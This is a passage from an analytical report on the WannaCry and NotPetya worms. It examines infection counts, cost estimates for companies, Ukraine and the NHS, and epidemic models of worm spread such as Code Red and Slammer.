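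Staff in Britain telephoned hundreds of colleagues around the world until they found one intact copy, in an office that a power cut had disconnected. Steinberg and colleagues place this office in Ghana. Its internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. Banks and Powell both say instead that the surviving server was in Lagos, Nigeria.

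The handover in Nigeria may be the source of the confusion. Banks led the recovery and should know, but his memory of the day is imperfect. In 2025 he recalled that everyone had left the Copenhagen office by 11 a.m., twelve minutes before the time Talos gives for when the M.E.Doc server began to divert requests. Powell had not yet joined the company, and Steinberg and colleagues rely heavily on a magazine article. The country is therefore uncertain, but all the accounts agree that a power cut saved the data. Banks thought this shortened the recovery by up to four weeks.

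Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Thousands of outside consultants helped, and the company trained sales staff to set up computers. It planned to send the new software to its offices on USB sticks, but the shops did not have enough. Full recovery took nearly two months according to Steinberg and colleagues, and three months according to Banks.

### WPP

WPP, a London-based group of advertising companies, was also infected with NotPetya through Ukrainian tax software. A day later, WPP's *Ransomware Attack* (2017) reported that the worm had affected some of the group's companies and that many had little or no disruption. The worst-affected parts took up to ten days to recover.

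Computer Weekly's *NotPetya attack cost up to £15m, says UK ad agency WPP* attributes this partly to WPP not having fully integrated its systems, so the worm could not spread from one part of the group to all the others. WPP had been trying to integrate them further. Martin Sorrell, its chief executive, later said that bringing the systems closer together had made WPP more vulnerable, and that it now had to decide which ones to keep apart (Insurance Journal, 2018). He also said Microsoft's patches had not stopped the attack.

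WPP's separate systems explain its limited damage better than its fast reaction does. The worm struck at around midday in Britain, when people were at work, and the company shut down its systems. But at Merck and Maersk the worm did most of its damage within minutes, before anyone could have understood what was happening. A shutdown protects only the parts of a network that the worm has not yet reached, and WPP seems to have had many of those. WPP has not said which passwords the worm found there, however, so it may just have been luckier than Maersk in who had logged in.

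The law firm DLA Piper fared worse. Its infection began on a finance server in Ukraine, and about two-thirds of its computers went out of action, according to ABA Journal's *DLA Piper had planned a cyberbreach response before major malware attack*. Like WPP, the firm shut everything down in response, so it is unclear how many of those computers the worm had infected.

### How many machines did NotPetya infect?

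Nobody knows how many machines NotPetya infected. Microsoft initially reported that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine had encountered the worm, and that it had reached 64 other countries. Neowin reported that within days Microsoft put the worldwide total at fewer than 20,000 machines, more than 70% of them in Ukraine. Microsoft said it had expected more infections from such a sophisticated worm.

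Microsoft's figures cannot be a full count. They imply that fewer than 6,000 machines were infected outside Ukraine, but Merck and Maersk together lost at least 85,000, nearly all of them in other countries. Merck alone had about 20,000 infected machines after five minutes.

Microsoft's count came from telemetry, the reports its software sends back from customers' computers. The count would have missed machines at the many large companies that use another firm's antivirus program or block such reports. Computers that NotPetya had disabled or staff had unplugged could not send reports either. But the count may also have included machines on which Microsoft's software had blocked the worm. Microsoft did not say what share of the world's computers it could observe, so there is no reliable way to estimate a worldwide total from its count.

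Counts of victims vary even more:

| Count | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in Ukraine, by the morning after | Fewer than 150 | Symantec, in eWeek |
| Companies in Ukraine | More than 2,000 | Ukrainian police, in Cisco Talos |
| Companies worldwide | About 600 | Powell, in Dark Reading |
| Companies worldwide | 7,000 | Banks, in Infosecurity Magazine |

Symantec's figure was early and, like Microsoft's, is probably based on reports from its own customers' machines. Powell's total is lower than the number the police confirmed in Ukraine alone, so he may have meant only large or foreign companies. The police figure is the most credible of the four because it counts confirmed cases, but it covers only Ukraine.

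The common statement that most of the infections were in Ukraine has the same weakness. CCDCOE puts the country's share at 80% of affected systems. If Merck and Maersk had 85,000 infected machines outside Ukraine, an 80% share would require at least 340,000 inside it. That is possible, given how many businesses used M.E.Doc, but no one has published a count anywhere near that high. A June 2017 forecast of how much of NotPetya's spread would be outside Ukraine therefore still couldn't be checked today.

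## How much did the two worms cost, and how reliable are the figures?

The usual estimates of total cost are $4 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, but nobody has published a calculation behind either. A modelling company produced the WannaCry figure four days after the outbreak began, and the NotPetya figure came from the White House. The most reliable figures are the losses that large companies reported after NotPetya, which add up to a little over $2 billion.

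Some of the disagreement is about what to count. An infected organisation's direct loss includes repairs, lost sales and idle staff. The downstream loss is what its customers lose because the organisation has stopped working. For example, a factory may run out of parts while its shipping company is offline. For most published totals, it is unclear whether downstream losses are included.

### The $4 billion for WannaCry

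The $4 billion figure came from Cyence, a company that modelled cyber risk for insurers. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion*, published on 16 May 2017, called it an estimate of "potential" costs and said that other groups expected losses in the hundreds of millions. *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017) reported that KnowBe4, a company that trains office staff to spot fraudulent emails, put the damage from the first four days at more than $1 billion. KnowBe4's total included lost data and harm to reputations, both very hard to price.

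Reports of Cyence's own estimates conflict. On 28 June, the day after NotPetya's release, Reuters (2017) reported that Cyence expected the two worms together to cost $8 billion. In July, Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (2017) gave $8 billion for WannaCry alone and $850 million for NotPetya. Dark Reading's *Catastrophic Cloud Attack Costs Would Rival that of Hurricane Damages*, about the same Cyence report, still gave $4 billion for WannaCry. Cyence may have doubled its estimate, or someone may have mistaken the combined figure for WannaCry's.

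The $4 billion estimate is the one that has remained in use. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collected published loss estimates for major cyber events and found three sources for WannaCry, all giving $4 billion. Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance at the University of Kent, thinks such matching figures are probably copies of one another. In December 2017, White House adviser Tom Bossert wrote that WannaCry had "cost billions" (Reuters, *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly Responsible'*, 2017). He gave no exact figure and could have been relying on Cyence.

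WannaCry's victims had made 302 ransom payments worth $116,542 by 25 May, according to Johnson. If the $4 billion estimate is right, the attack cost victims more than $30,000 for every dollar the attackers had collected, so the damage could not be estimated from the ransom demand.

### The $10 billion for NotPetya

When the White House blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, it said only that the attack had caused "billions of dollars in damage", Dark Reading reported. The $10 billion figure became widely known that August through Andy Greenberg's Wired article, which attributed it to a White House assessment. The White House has not published the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell which countries it covered or whether it included downstream losses.

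Johansmeyer considers the White House's estimate the most credible and is reassured that the others, once he removes the outliers, fall between $8 billion and $10 billion. But the $8 billion comes from an off-the-cuff remark he made at an insurance workshop in 2023, so this agreement is weak support for the White House's estimate.

Cyence's estimate of $850 million was certainly too low, since Merck and FedEx alone later reported more than $1 billion in costs between them. Reuters' *Cyber ‘Worm’ Attack Hits Global Corporate Earnings* (2017) repeated the estimate on 2 August and also reported that Merck did not yet know its full costs.

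In *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, Welburn and Strong (2021) tried to calculate how losses spread from one company to the rest of the economy. According to Johansmeyer, their estimates for NotPetya range from $3 billion to $57 billion. Welburn and Strong used input-output analysis, which starts from a table of how much each industry buys from every other. Economists can use the table to estimate how a drop in one industry's output affects the industries that depend on it, and then the industries that depend on those. Welburn and Strong adapted the method to start with an outage at a single company.

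Such a model can produce widely different answers. Suppose manufacturers spend 5 cents on shipping for every dollar of goods they produce, and a worm stops $100 million worth of shipping. They lose $2 billion of production if they cannot replace any of that shipping, but $200 million if they can replace 90% of it. The table shows what manufacturers normally buy, but not how quickly they could find another shipping company.

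Johansmeyer dismisses both ends of the range as extreme outliers and criticises the method as "fluid". A range this wide is of little use to an insurer, but it probably reflects how little anyone knows about NotPetya's total cost more fairly than the narrow range Johansmeyer prefers.

### What large companies reported

Another approach is to add up the losses that victims reported. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, searched companies' filings with the US financial regulator and checked more than 4,500 newspaper articles by hand. They left out companies in Ukraine and Russia, and organisations such as hospitals and government agencies that do not appear in financial databases. They found eight listed companies with reported losses and usable records of customers and suppliers.

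The table sets their figures beside those in *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk*, a report from the EastWest Institute, an American think tank.

| Company | Loss in Crosignani and colleagues | Loss in *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | $870 million |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | $400 million |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | $300 million |
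| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser (household goods) | $117 million | $129 million |
| Nuance (medical dictation software) | $92 million | Not listed |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Not listed |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Not listed |
| Saint-Gobain (building materials) | Not included | $384 million |

The eight losses in the middle column add up to about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues left out Saint-Gobain because they had no record of its customers before the attack. Adding its loss brings the total to $2.2 billion, or $2.4 billion with the higher figures for the other companies.

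The largest disagreement is over Merck. The $670 million covers only 2017, so the higher figure may include costs from the following year. Totals also grew as companies learned more. A review by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gave a total of $1.2 billion "and climbing" for all companies that had reported losses, based on a count by the security company Cybereason. At that point, FedEx had reported losses of $300 million and Nuance $68 million.

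Even these reported losses measure different things. Nuance's $92 million consists of $68 million in lost revenue and $24 million in repairs. Lost revenue usually exceeds lost profit, because a company that sells less also spends less on materials. Beiersdorf said that €35 million of its sales had moved from one quarter to the next, so those sales were delayed rather than lost. Some of Maersk's missing business presumably went to other shipping lines, which made it a loss to Maersk's shareholders but not to the world economy.

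However, the list omits many victims, because private companies, hospitals and government offices did not have to tell investors what the attack had cost. A total of $10 billion is therefore possible, but about three-quarters of it would have to come from organisations that published no figures or from downstream losses.

### Ukraine's share

Ukraine was NotPetya's intended target, so its losses help show how much of the damage was collateral. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security company ESET's claim that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. The usual estimate of Ukraine's loss is up to $560 million, or 0.5% of its annual economic output.

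These two figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.2 billion that the nine companies lost was only 20% of the total, Ukraine would have lost about $9 billion, or 8% of its output. A loss that large would have been obvious in the national accounts. ESET's 80% was more likely a share of the infections it had detected than of the money lost.

The $560 million figure is also poorly supported. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, traced it to Oleksandr Danyliuk, then Ukraine's finance minister, who called 0.5% of output the "boldest assumption". That was an upper limit, but it later came to be used as the estimate. The Ukrainian news site hromadske quoted Danyliuk from an Associated Press story that seems to be no longer available. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer took the figure from hromadske, and other researchers adopted it. Johansmeyer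 found no explanation of how the minister had arrived at it.

Johansmeyer suggests that Ukraine's loss could have been as low as $200 million. This figure is 0.2% of the country's output, the threshold that insurance researchers use to decide whether a cyber loss is significant. Johansmeyer assumes that NotPetya crossed this threshold, so the figure is not evidence of what Ukrainian businesses actually lost.

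About four-fifths of the known direct loss was outside Ukraine, based on $560 million for Ukraine and $2.2 billion for the nine foreign companies. This is almost the reverse of ESET's split. The true foreign share was probably lower, because small Ukrainian firms are the least likely to have recorded their losses. Counting other foreign victims would raise it, including companies in Russia, where the Irregular Warfare Initiative gives only a combined cost for all of 2017's cyberattacks. Most of the infected machines could have been in Ukraine while most of the cost fell elsewhere, because an hour's outage costs Merck far more than it costs a small shop.

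### What the victims' customers lost

The best evidence on downstream losses comes from Crosignani and colleagues. They used FactSet Revere, a database of almost a million links between companies and their suppliers, to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight victims. They combined this data with company accounts from 2014 to 2018. Their full sample had 15,781 companies and excluded banks and other financial firms.

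Profits rise and fall for many reasons, so the researchers needed a comparison group. For each customer of a victim, they looked for companies in the same country, industry and size group that did not buy from any of the eight victims. They give the example of two American makers of medical equipment, one that ships with Maersk and one that ships with Evergreen, whose operations NotPetya did not disrupt. If the Maersk customer's profits fell by more after June 2017, the extra fall is an estimate of what the attack cost it.

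This is called a difference-in-differences design. In simplified form, the researchers fitted the following equation to each company's accounts in each year:

profit ÷ assets = the company's usual level + that year's level for similar companies + β × D + error

D is 1 for a victim's customer in 2017 and 2018, and 0 otherwise, so β is the extra change in customers' profits after the attack. The estimate was −0.013, which means customers' profits fell by 1.3 cents per dollar of assets relative to similar companies. The median company in the sample earned about 5 cents per dollar, so the fall was about a quarter of a typical company's profits.

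The design is good in several ways. NotPetya arrived through Ukrainian tax software, which had nothing to do with how well an American customer of Maersk was run. Before the attack, customers' profits had followed a similar path to the comparison group's. The result also hardly changed when the comparison was limited to companies with suppliers in the same industries as the victims.

The result is still imprecise, with a standard error of 0.6 cents and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.5 cents. The method may also overstate the loss to the whole economy. If an unaffected manufacturer picked up orders that a Maersk customer could not fill, the gap between the two would include both the customer's loss and its rival's gain.

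#### The $7.3 billion estimate

Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers lost $7.3 billion in total, about four times what the eight victims had reported, and they call this estimate conservative. It is the study's most quoted number, but it follows less directly from the regression than it appears to.

The researchers say they combined the 1.3 cents with the number of customers, their average assets and their average profit rates. The published averages put the customers' combined profits at about $560 billion a year, and 1.3% of that is $7.3 billion. But the regression found a fall equal to 1.3% of assets, not 1.3% of profits. The customers owned about $9 trillion in assets, so applying the result literally would give a loss of nearly $120 billion a year.

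A few weeks of disruption at eight companies cannot plausibly have cost their customers that much. The estimate is probably too high because the largest quarter of the customers hold about four-fifths of the assets, but the regression gives a medium-sized manufacturer the same weight as a very large one. A very large company is unlikely to lose a quarter of its profits because a delivery company is late. The study is good evidence that customers lost money, but not a reliable measure of how much. The fourfold ratio has the same weakness.

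Adding the $7.3 billion to the $1.8 billion in direct losses gives $9.1 billion, close to the White House's figure. This doesn't confirm that figure, because the study leaves out Ukraine and most of the victims, and nobody knows whether the White House included customers' losses.

#### Which customers lost most

The effect was concentrated among customers that could not easily replace the supplier. Customers with four or fewer suppliers in the victim's industry earned 2.9 cents less per dollar of assets, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The estimated loss was 1.7 cents for customers of victims that spent more on research relative to sales, a rough sign of specialised products. For customers of the other victims, it was 0.4 cents, too small to distinguish from zero.

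The profits of the victims' suppliers did not fall significantly. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that these suppliers could still deliver to the victims or sell to someone else. The measurable losses stopped at the victims' direct customers, with no effect found on those customers' own customers. One reason may be that the direct customers could absorb the losses. They used up cash and drew more on their bank credit, at higher interest rates, but did not cut jobs or investment. The researchers note that the economy was growing at the time and that the losses might have spread further in a recession.

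Within six months, customers had also found 13% to 15% more new suppliers in the victims' industries than comparable companies had. In 2018 these customers became more likely to drop the supplier that NotPetya had hit. Some of the victims' costs therefore came after they had repaired their computers, and a total calculated in 2017 would not have included them.

To predict downstream losses, a forecaster would therefore need to know who buys from each infected company and how many other suppliers those customers have. Neither depends on the worm's code or on which computers are patched. But if the study is right that the losses stop after one step along the supply chain, the forecaster would not have to trace them through the whole economy.

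### The health service's bill

Two careful estimates of WannaCry's damage to England's health service differ by a factor of more than 15. In October 2018 the Department of Health and Social Care estimated that the attack had cost the NHS £92 million. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) put the value of lost hospital activity at £5.9 million.

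Most of the gap comes from IT costs, which Ghafur and colleagues did not try to count. The department attributed £72 million of its total to IT work in the weeks after the attack and £0.5 million to IT support during it. The remaining £19 million or so, for care that the NHS could not provide, is the part comparable with Ghafur and colleagues' estimate.

That is still about three times as much as Ghafur and colleagues found. The department made a broad estimate of disruption across the service, while Ghafur and colleagues used hospital records to compare the week of the attack with normal weeks. Across all trusts, they found no significant change in activity. At infected trusts, admissions fell by about 6% a day, with planned admissions down 9% and emergency admissions down 4%. They valued the lost activity at £4 million for admissions, £1.3 million for outpatient appointments and £0.6 million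 for emergency departments.

The lower estimate is better evidence for what it measures, because it comes from patient records. But it covers only the trusts counted as infected, which were fewer than half of those WannaCry disrupted. Hospital records also leave out GP practices, and the price of an appointment does not include the cost to a patient of waiting longer for it. Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in deaths, although they called this a crude measure of harm.

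The £92 million is probably closer to the full cost, but most of it is repair costs, which are also the least certain part. A trust that replaced old computers after the attack may have had to replace them soon anyway. Whether to count these replacements as damage from the worm or as overdue maintenance is a judgement that could change the total by tens of millions of pounds.

### Did earlier malware cost more?

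Johansmeyer disputes the White House's claim that NotPetya was the most costly cyberattack in history. His dataset covers 24 events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 prices and affected many victims. NotPetya ranks tenth, at $13 billion adjusted for inflation, and WannaCry ties for eleventh, at $5.2 billion. The list also includes events that were not attacks, such as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which was caused by a faulty update to security software.

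The four most expensive events all involved malware that spread mainly by email:

| Event | Year | Loss in 2025 prices | How Johansmeyer chose the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $73 billion | Took the higher of two groups of estimates because mi2g supported it |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $72.8 billion | Took a figure from several popular articles that agreed with mi2g |
| Klez | 2001 | $39.6 billion | Took mi2g's figure, about twice the estimates in the lower group |
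| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $32.3 billion | Took the highest group of estimates, which may be copies of one another |

The British security consultancy mi2g published many loss estimates in the early 2000s without explaining its methods. Critics at the time accused it of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. Johansmeyer takes this criticism as perhaps the best sign of mi2g's credibility. That is a strange argument, since people also criticise firms for being wrong. He used mi2g's numbers to choose or support his estimates for the email worms SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which account for about $204 billion of the dataset's $356 billion.

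Many of the other figures come from popular articles with titles such as "The Top 10 Worst Computer Viruses in History". Johansmeyer found 93 estimates in 20 sources, eight of which were lists of this kind covering five or more events each. The only source for Chernobyl, a 1998 virus, gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". Johansmeyer took "several billion" to mean at least $2 billion, because it implies a plural, and settled on $1 billion. He describes the result as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

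Johansmeyer acknowledges these problems and invites others to improve the data. He also argues that exaggeration would not change his main conclusion, that cyber catastrophes cost much less than natural disasters. All 24 events together cost only slightly more than the $320 billion in losses from natural disasters in 2024. If the estimates are too high, the real difference is even larger. His argument is reasonable, though downstream losses missing from the estimates would make the difference smaller.

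His second conclusion depends much more on the quality of the data. About 82% of the losses date from 1998 to 2004, and he infers that cyber catastrophes have become less frequent and less severe as security has matured. But the early figures rely most on mi2g and popular lists. If those sources exaggerated losses more than later ones did, some of the apparent decline comes from the change in sources.

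For NotPetya to have cost more than SoBig, the estimate for SoBig would have to be more than five times too high. An error that large is plausible, because professional modellers at Cyence estimated NotPetya's cost in the weeks after the attack at less than a tenth of the figure that most people now use.

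## Can a worm's spread be calculated from the network and its patch level?

Forecasters can calculate a worm's spread fairly well if they know how fast it probes, how many machines it can infect and which of those machines can connect to each other. Researchers have done this for several worms since 2001, but almost always afterward, using data from the outbreak itself. Nobody had data that good for WannaCry or NotPetya before their release. Internet scans could not detect most of the machines at risk, and a small error in counting them can cause a very large error in the forecast.

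### The standard model

The simplest model describes a worm that picks internet addresses at random and tries to infect whatever machine it finds there. It has the same form as a basic model of an infectious disease:

new infections per second = b × I × (1 − I/N)

b = probe rate × N ÷ 2^32

I is the number of machines infected so far, and N is the number of vulnerable machines. The probe rate is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second. The system these worms searched has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses, so the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine is N ÷ 2^32. Multiplying this chance by the probe rate gives b, the number of others each infected machine infects per second at the start of an outbreak.

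The last part of the formula, 1 − I/N, is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has not yet infected. This share is close to 1 at first, so the number of infections grows exponentially. It falls towards 0 as the worm runs out of new machines and wastes its probes on old ones. If the worm starts on I₀ machines, the number infected after t seconds is:

I = N ÷ (1 + (N/I₀ − 1) × e^(−bt))

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) sets out the assumptions behind this model, which are that every infected machine probes at the same rate and that nobody patches, repairs or switches off a machine during the outbreak. The model also ignores any spread behind firewalls. This is a serious omission for WannaCry, and it rules the model out for NotPetya, which did not search the internet at all.

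### Why early forecasts are so sensitive to patching

Suppose a hypothetical worm starts on 10 machines and each infected machine probes 10 addresses per second. If 300,000 machines are vulnerable, the number infected doubles about every 17 minutes at first. If owners had patched half of those machines before the release, N would be 150,000 and the doubling time would be 33 minutes. The formula gives these results:

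| Time since release | Infected if N = 300,000 | Infected if N = 150,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 120 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 3 hours | 17,800 | 430 | 41 |
| 5 hours | 272,000 | 5,200 | 52 |
| 7 hours | 299,800 | 46,000 | 6.5 |
| 12 hours | 300,000 | 149,400 | 2 |

Halving the number of vulnerable machines (N) halves the final size of the outbreak, but it cuts the number infected after three hours about 40-fold. In that time, the number of infected machines doubles about 11 times if 300,000 machines are vulnerable, but only five or six times if 150,000 are.

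A forecaster who overestimates N by a factor of two will therefore predict twice as many infections as occur if the worm runs its course, but could predict 40 or 50 times as many if something stops it early, as the kill switch did with WannaCry. An error in the probe rate has much the same effect on the early count but does not change the predicted final size.

Chance also affects how fast a worm spreads, because a worm that probes at random may find its first few victims quickly or slowly. Rohloff and Basar point out that two worms with similar properties can therefore spread at different overall rates. In the example with 300,000 vulnerable machines, chance alone would typically move the three-hour count about 30% up or down, much less than misjudging N would. If the worm started on one machine instead of 10, the typical error from chance would be about as large as the forecast.

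### Code Red

Code Red was a worm that infected web servers running Microsoft software in July 2001. Its first version spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same lists of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines that day, then stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as programmed. Less than eight hours later, Stuart Staniford posted a first model of the outbreak, which he called "late night, hasty math", to a mailing list in a message titled *Code-Red* (2001).

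The standard model fitted Code Red's spread reasonably well. Staniford and colleagues applied it to the number of probes that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, each hour. The best fit for July was b = 1.8 per hour, meaning that each infected server initially found about 1.8 others per hour. When the worm reactivated on 1 August, b was only 0.7. The code had not changed, so they inferred that slightly under 40% as many servers were vulnerable as in July. They were using the model in reverse, to estimate the effect of patching from the worm's speed.

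Code Red's speed can be estimated from its code, and the estimate falls between two measurements. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) reports that each infected server ran 99 probes at once and that a probe timed out after 21 seconds without an answer. If every probe waited that long, a server would try 4.7 addresses per second. With 359,000 vulnerable servers, the formula then gives a doubling time of 29 minutes. The fit by Staniford and colleagues implies 23 minutes, and *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives 37 minutes.

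But the figure of 359,000 comes from counting the victims. Before the outbreak, a forecaster might have used a survey by the internet company Netcraft, which had found about 6 million servers running the relevant Microsoft software at the end of June. Using that number in the formula gives a doubling time of less than two minutes. Many of those servers were presumably already patched, or ran Windows NT, which the worm could not infect. The forecaster could have estimated the probe rate well from the code, but the best available survey would have made N about 17 times too high.

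Even after the outbreak, researchers disagreed about N, the number of vulnerable servers. Because the number of probes stopped rising several hours before midnight, Staniford and colleagues concluded that Code Red had found almost every vulnerable server by then. Zou and colleagues thought it had infected only about 60% of them. They extended the standard model to include owners patching and disconnecting machines during the day, and the worm's own traffic slowing parts of the internet. Unlike the standard model, theirs explains why the number of probes fell in the last few hours. Moore's data also show that more than 150,000 infected machines had stopped probing before midnight. The 60% estimate is therefore more convincing, but both models match the early hours well, so early data could not have shown which was right.

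Zou and colleagues chose the values in their model to match what had already happened. They acknowledged that forecasting a future worm would require determining these values beforehand, which they had no way to do. They also warned that such models cannot predict a stop built into the worm, which people can find only by reading the code.

They were more confident that chance had little effect. In 100 runs of their simulation, the results never differed by more than about 0.2% of the population, so they called a worm's spread "almost a deterministic process". Part of this regularity came from the simulation's design, because at the start each copy of the worm found a server after a fixed interval, whereas the time a real copy took would have varied by chance. Their result is a better guide to the later stages of an outbreak, when hundreds of thousands of random searches average out.

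### Slammer

On 25 January 2003, Slammer, or Sapphire, infected machines running Microsoft database software. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to another report by Moore's team, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). Slammer fitted into a single message, so it could send copies as fast as the infected machine's internet connection allowed, without waiting for a reply from each address as Code Red had to.

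In the early phase, each machine infected by Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses per second, and the worm infected at least 75,000 machines. With these inputs, the standard formula gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the actual 8.5 seconds. The two would match if about 88,000 machines had been vulnerable. That is quite possible, because Moore and colleagues stress that 75,000 is a minimum. A mistake in how Slammer chose addresses meant that many copies would never probe the networks the researchers were watching, so nobody knows the true number.

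Moore and colleagues found that the standard model fitted the worm's spread "extremely well" until the worm began to overload the networks it was using. After about three minutes, its total scanning rate levelled off at a little over 55 million probes per second. If 75,000 machines had each kept up their early speed, the rate would have been 300 million. To predict this limit, a forecaster would have needed to know how much traffic the victims' connections could carry, which the model leaves out.

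The number of infections would also have been a poor guide to the harm. Slammer did not delete or encrypt anything, but its traffic disabled cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle.

### When an outbreak dies out by itself

In the standard model, a worm eventually infects every vulnerable machine. In reality, owners disconnect or repair some infected machines. If they do this quickly enough, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak shrinks. The epidemic threshold is the point at which an outbreak changes from shrinking to growing.

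For a worm that scans at random, the average number of machines that each infected machine infects early on is b multiplied by the time it stays active. If infected machines stay active for an hour on average, the hypothetical worm that sends 10 probes per second can grow only if more than about 120,000 machines are vulnerable. If they stay active for two hours because owners react more slowly, the threshold falls to about 60,000.

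A threshold like this could be very useful, because raising the patch level slightly might prevent an outbreak. But the threshold depends on how quickly thousands of strangers react, which is hard to know in advance.

### Why network topology matters

Some malware can travel only along particular links. An email virus, for example, can reach only the people whose addresses it finds. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied how the pattern of such links affects an infection's survival. In their model, infected machines pass the infection to the machines they are linked to, and they also recover, after which they can catch it again. The spreading rate, λ, is the rate of infection divided by the rate of recovery. The infection persists only if λ is above this threshold:

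λc = ⟨k⟩ ÷ ⟨k²⟩

Here k is the number of links a machine has, ⟨k⟩ is its average over all machines, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. If every machine has six links, the threshold is 6 ÷ 36, or 0.167. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's longer paper, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, reports a threshold of 0.164 from a simulated network in which machines had about six links each.

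Because the formula squares the number of links, a few highly connected machines can lower the threshold a great deal. In a network of 1,000 machines where 990 have two links and 10 have 200, the average is about four links. If every machine had four, the threshold would be 0.25, but the ten hubs lower it to about 0.01. A hub is more likely than other machines to catch the infection and can then spread it to many more.

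A scale-free network contains a few hubs with far more links than the average machine. In many such networks, ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network gets larger, so the threshold falls towards zero. Even an infection that spreads very weakly can then survive, though it may do so only at a low level. With an average of six links and a λ of 0.065, the model predicts that about 1% of machines will be infected at any time. In a network where every machine had six links, the same infection would die out.

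Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used this result to explain how viruses of the late 1990s could last so long while each infected only a tiny fraction of computers. Records of 814 viruses showed that those that survived their first two months typically lasted another 7 to 14 months, although antivirus companies usually had a remedy within weeks. A scale-free network would allow a virus to persist this long at such a low level of infection.

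#### Scanning worms do not need hubs

The result does not apply to worms like Code Red or to WannaCry's random search. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues (2004) point out in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* that a scanning worm can try any address, so every machine has roughly the same, very large number of links, and there are no hubs to protect. The result also assumes that machines can be reinfected, which is wrong once owners have patched them. For these worms, the threshold depends on the probe rate, the number of vulnerable machines and the speed of repair.

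Balthrop and colleagues also argue that the shape of the network depends on the malware, since the same computers form one network for a worm that exploits file sharing, another for an email virus, and another for malware that uses administrators' access. They measured a network of the last kind, with 518 users and 382 machines, at a large corporation, and counted two machines as linked if any user had administrator rights on both. The machines were so densely linked that protecting the best-connected few would not have stopped a worm.

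In 2017, NotPetya spread through Maersk using administrators' logins. A map of the company's cables and firewalls would not have shown which computers those logins could reach.

Protecting a few machines can greatly limit a worm's spread. In a later study, *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks*, Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) simulated attacks on six networks taken from a large retailer's traffic records. In one network, a strong attack infected 97% of the machines. Securing 50 carefully chosen machines, or 0.08% of the network, before the same attack cut the share infected to 1%.

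The two studies disagree mainly because they define a link differently. Chernikova and colleagues linked two machines only if they had exchanged traffic, but a scanning worm also tries machines that the infected machine has never communicated with. The retailer could therefore expect such a large benefit only if its firewalls also blocked unused connections. Otherwise, Balthrop and colleagues' dense network is a better guide to how a worm would spread.

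### When one unpatched machine is enough

Suppose a worm like NotPetya enters a company with 500 computers, all of which can connect to one another. It needs to break into only one unpatched machine, where it will find an administrator's password that opens all the others. If each computer has a 1% chance of lacking the patch, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. So a company that has patched 99% of its machines is almost certain to lose all of them. If it had patched 99.9%, the chance would be 39%.

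This calculation assumes that unpatched machines are scattered at random, which is rarely true. *Hybrid Epidemics* (2014), a study of the Conficker worm, notes that computers on the same local network tend to have similar systems, so if one is vulnerable, the others probably are too. Suppose the 500 computers are in ten offices, and each office has a 1% chance of having missed the patch on all its machines. The expected patch level is still 99%, but the chance that the worm finds an unpatched machine falls from 99.3% to 9.6%.

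Two companies can therefore report the same patch level and face very different risks. Forecasting the average loss is also of little use to either. If a company has a 39% chance of losing all 500 of its machines, its expected loss is 195, but it will lose either all of them or hardly any.

### Models fitted to WannaCry

Detailed recordings of real attacks are hard to obtain, and researchers cannot ethically release a worm on a working network. In *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022), Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues therefore studied recordings of WannaCry on 51 virtual machines (simulated computers) cut off from the internet. Across the 15 recorded runs, the worm used one, four or eight simultaneous searches and waited from half a second to 20 seconds between probes.

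The infected machines paused for irregular periods and then resumed probing, whereas the standard model assumes a steady rate. Most went quiet long before the recording ended. The researchers added a "dormant" state to represent the pauses. In their model, a susceptible machine becomes infected, may switch back and forth between infected and dormant, and eventually recovers. The model has separate rates for infection, recovery, becoming dormant and waking up.

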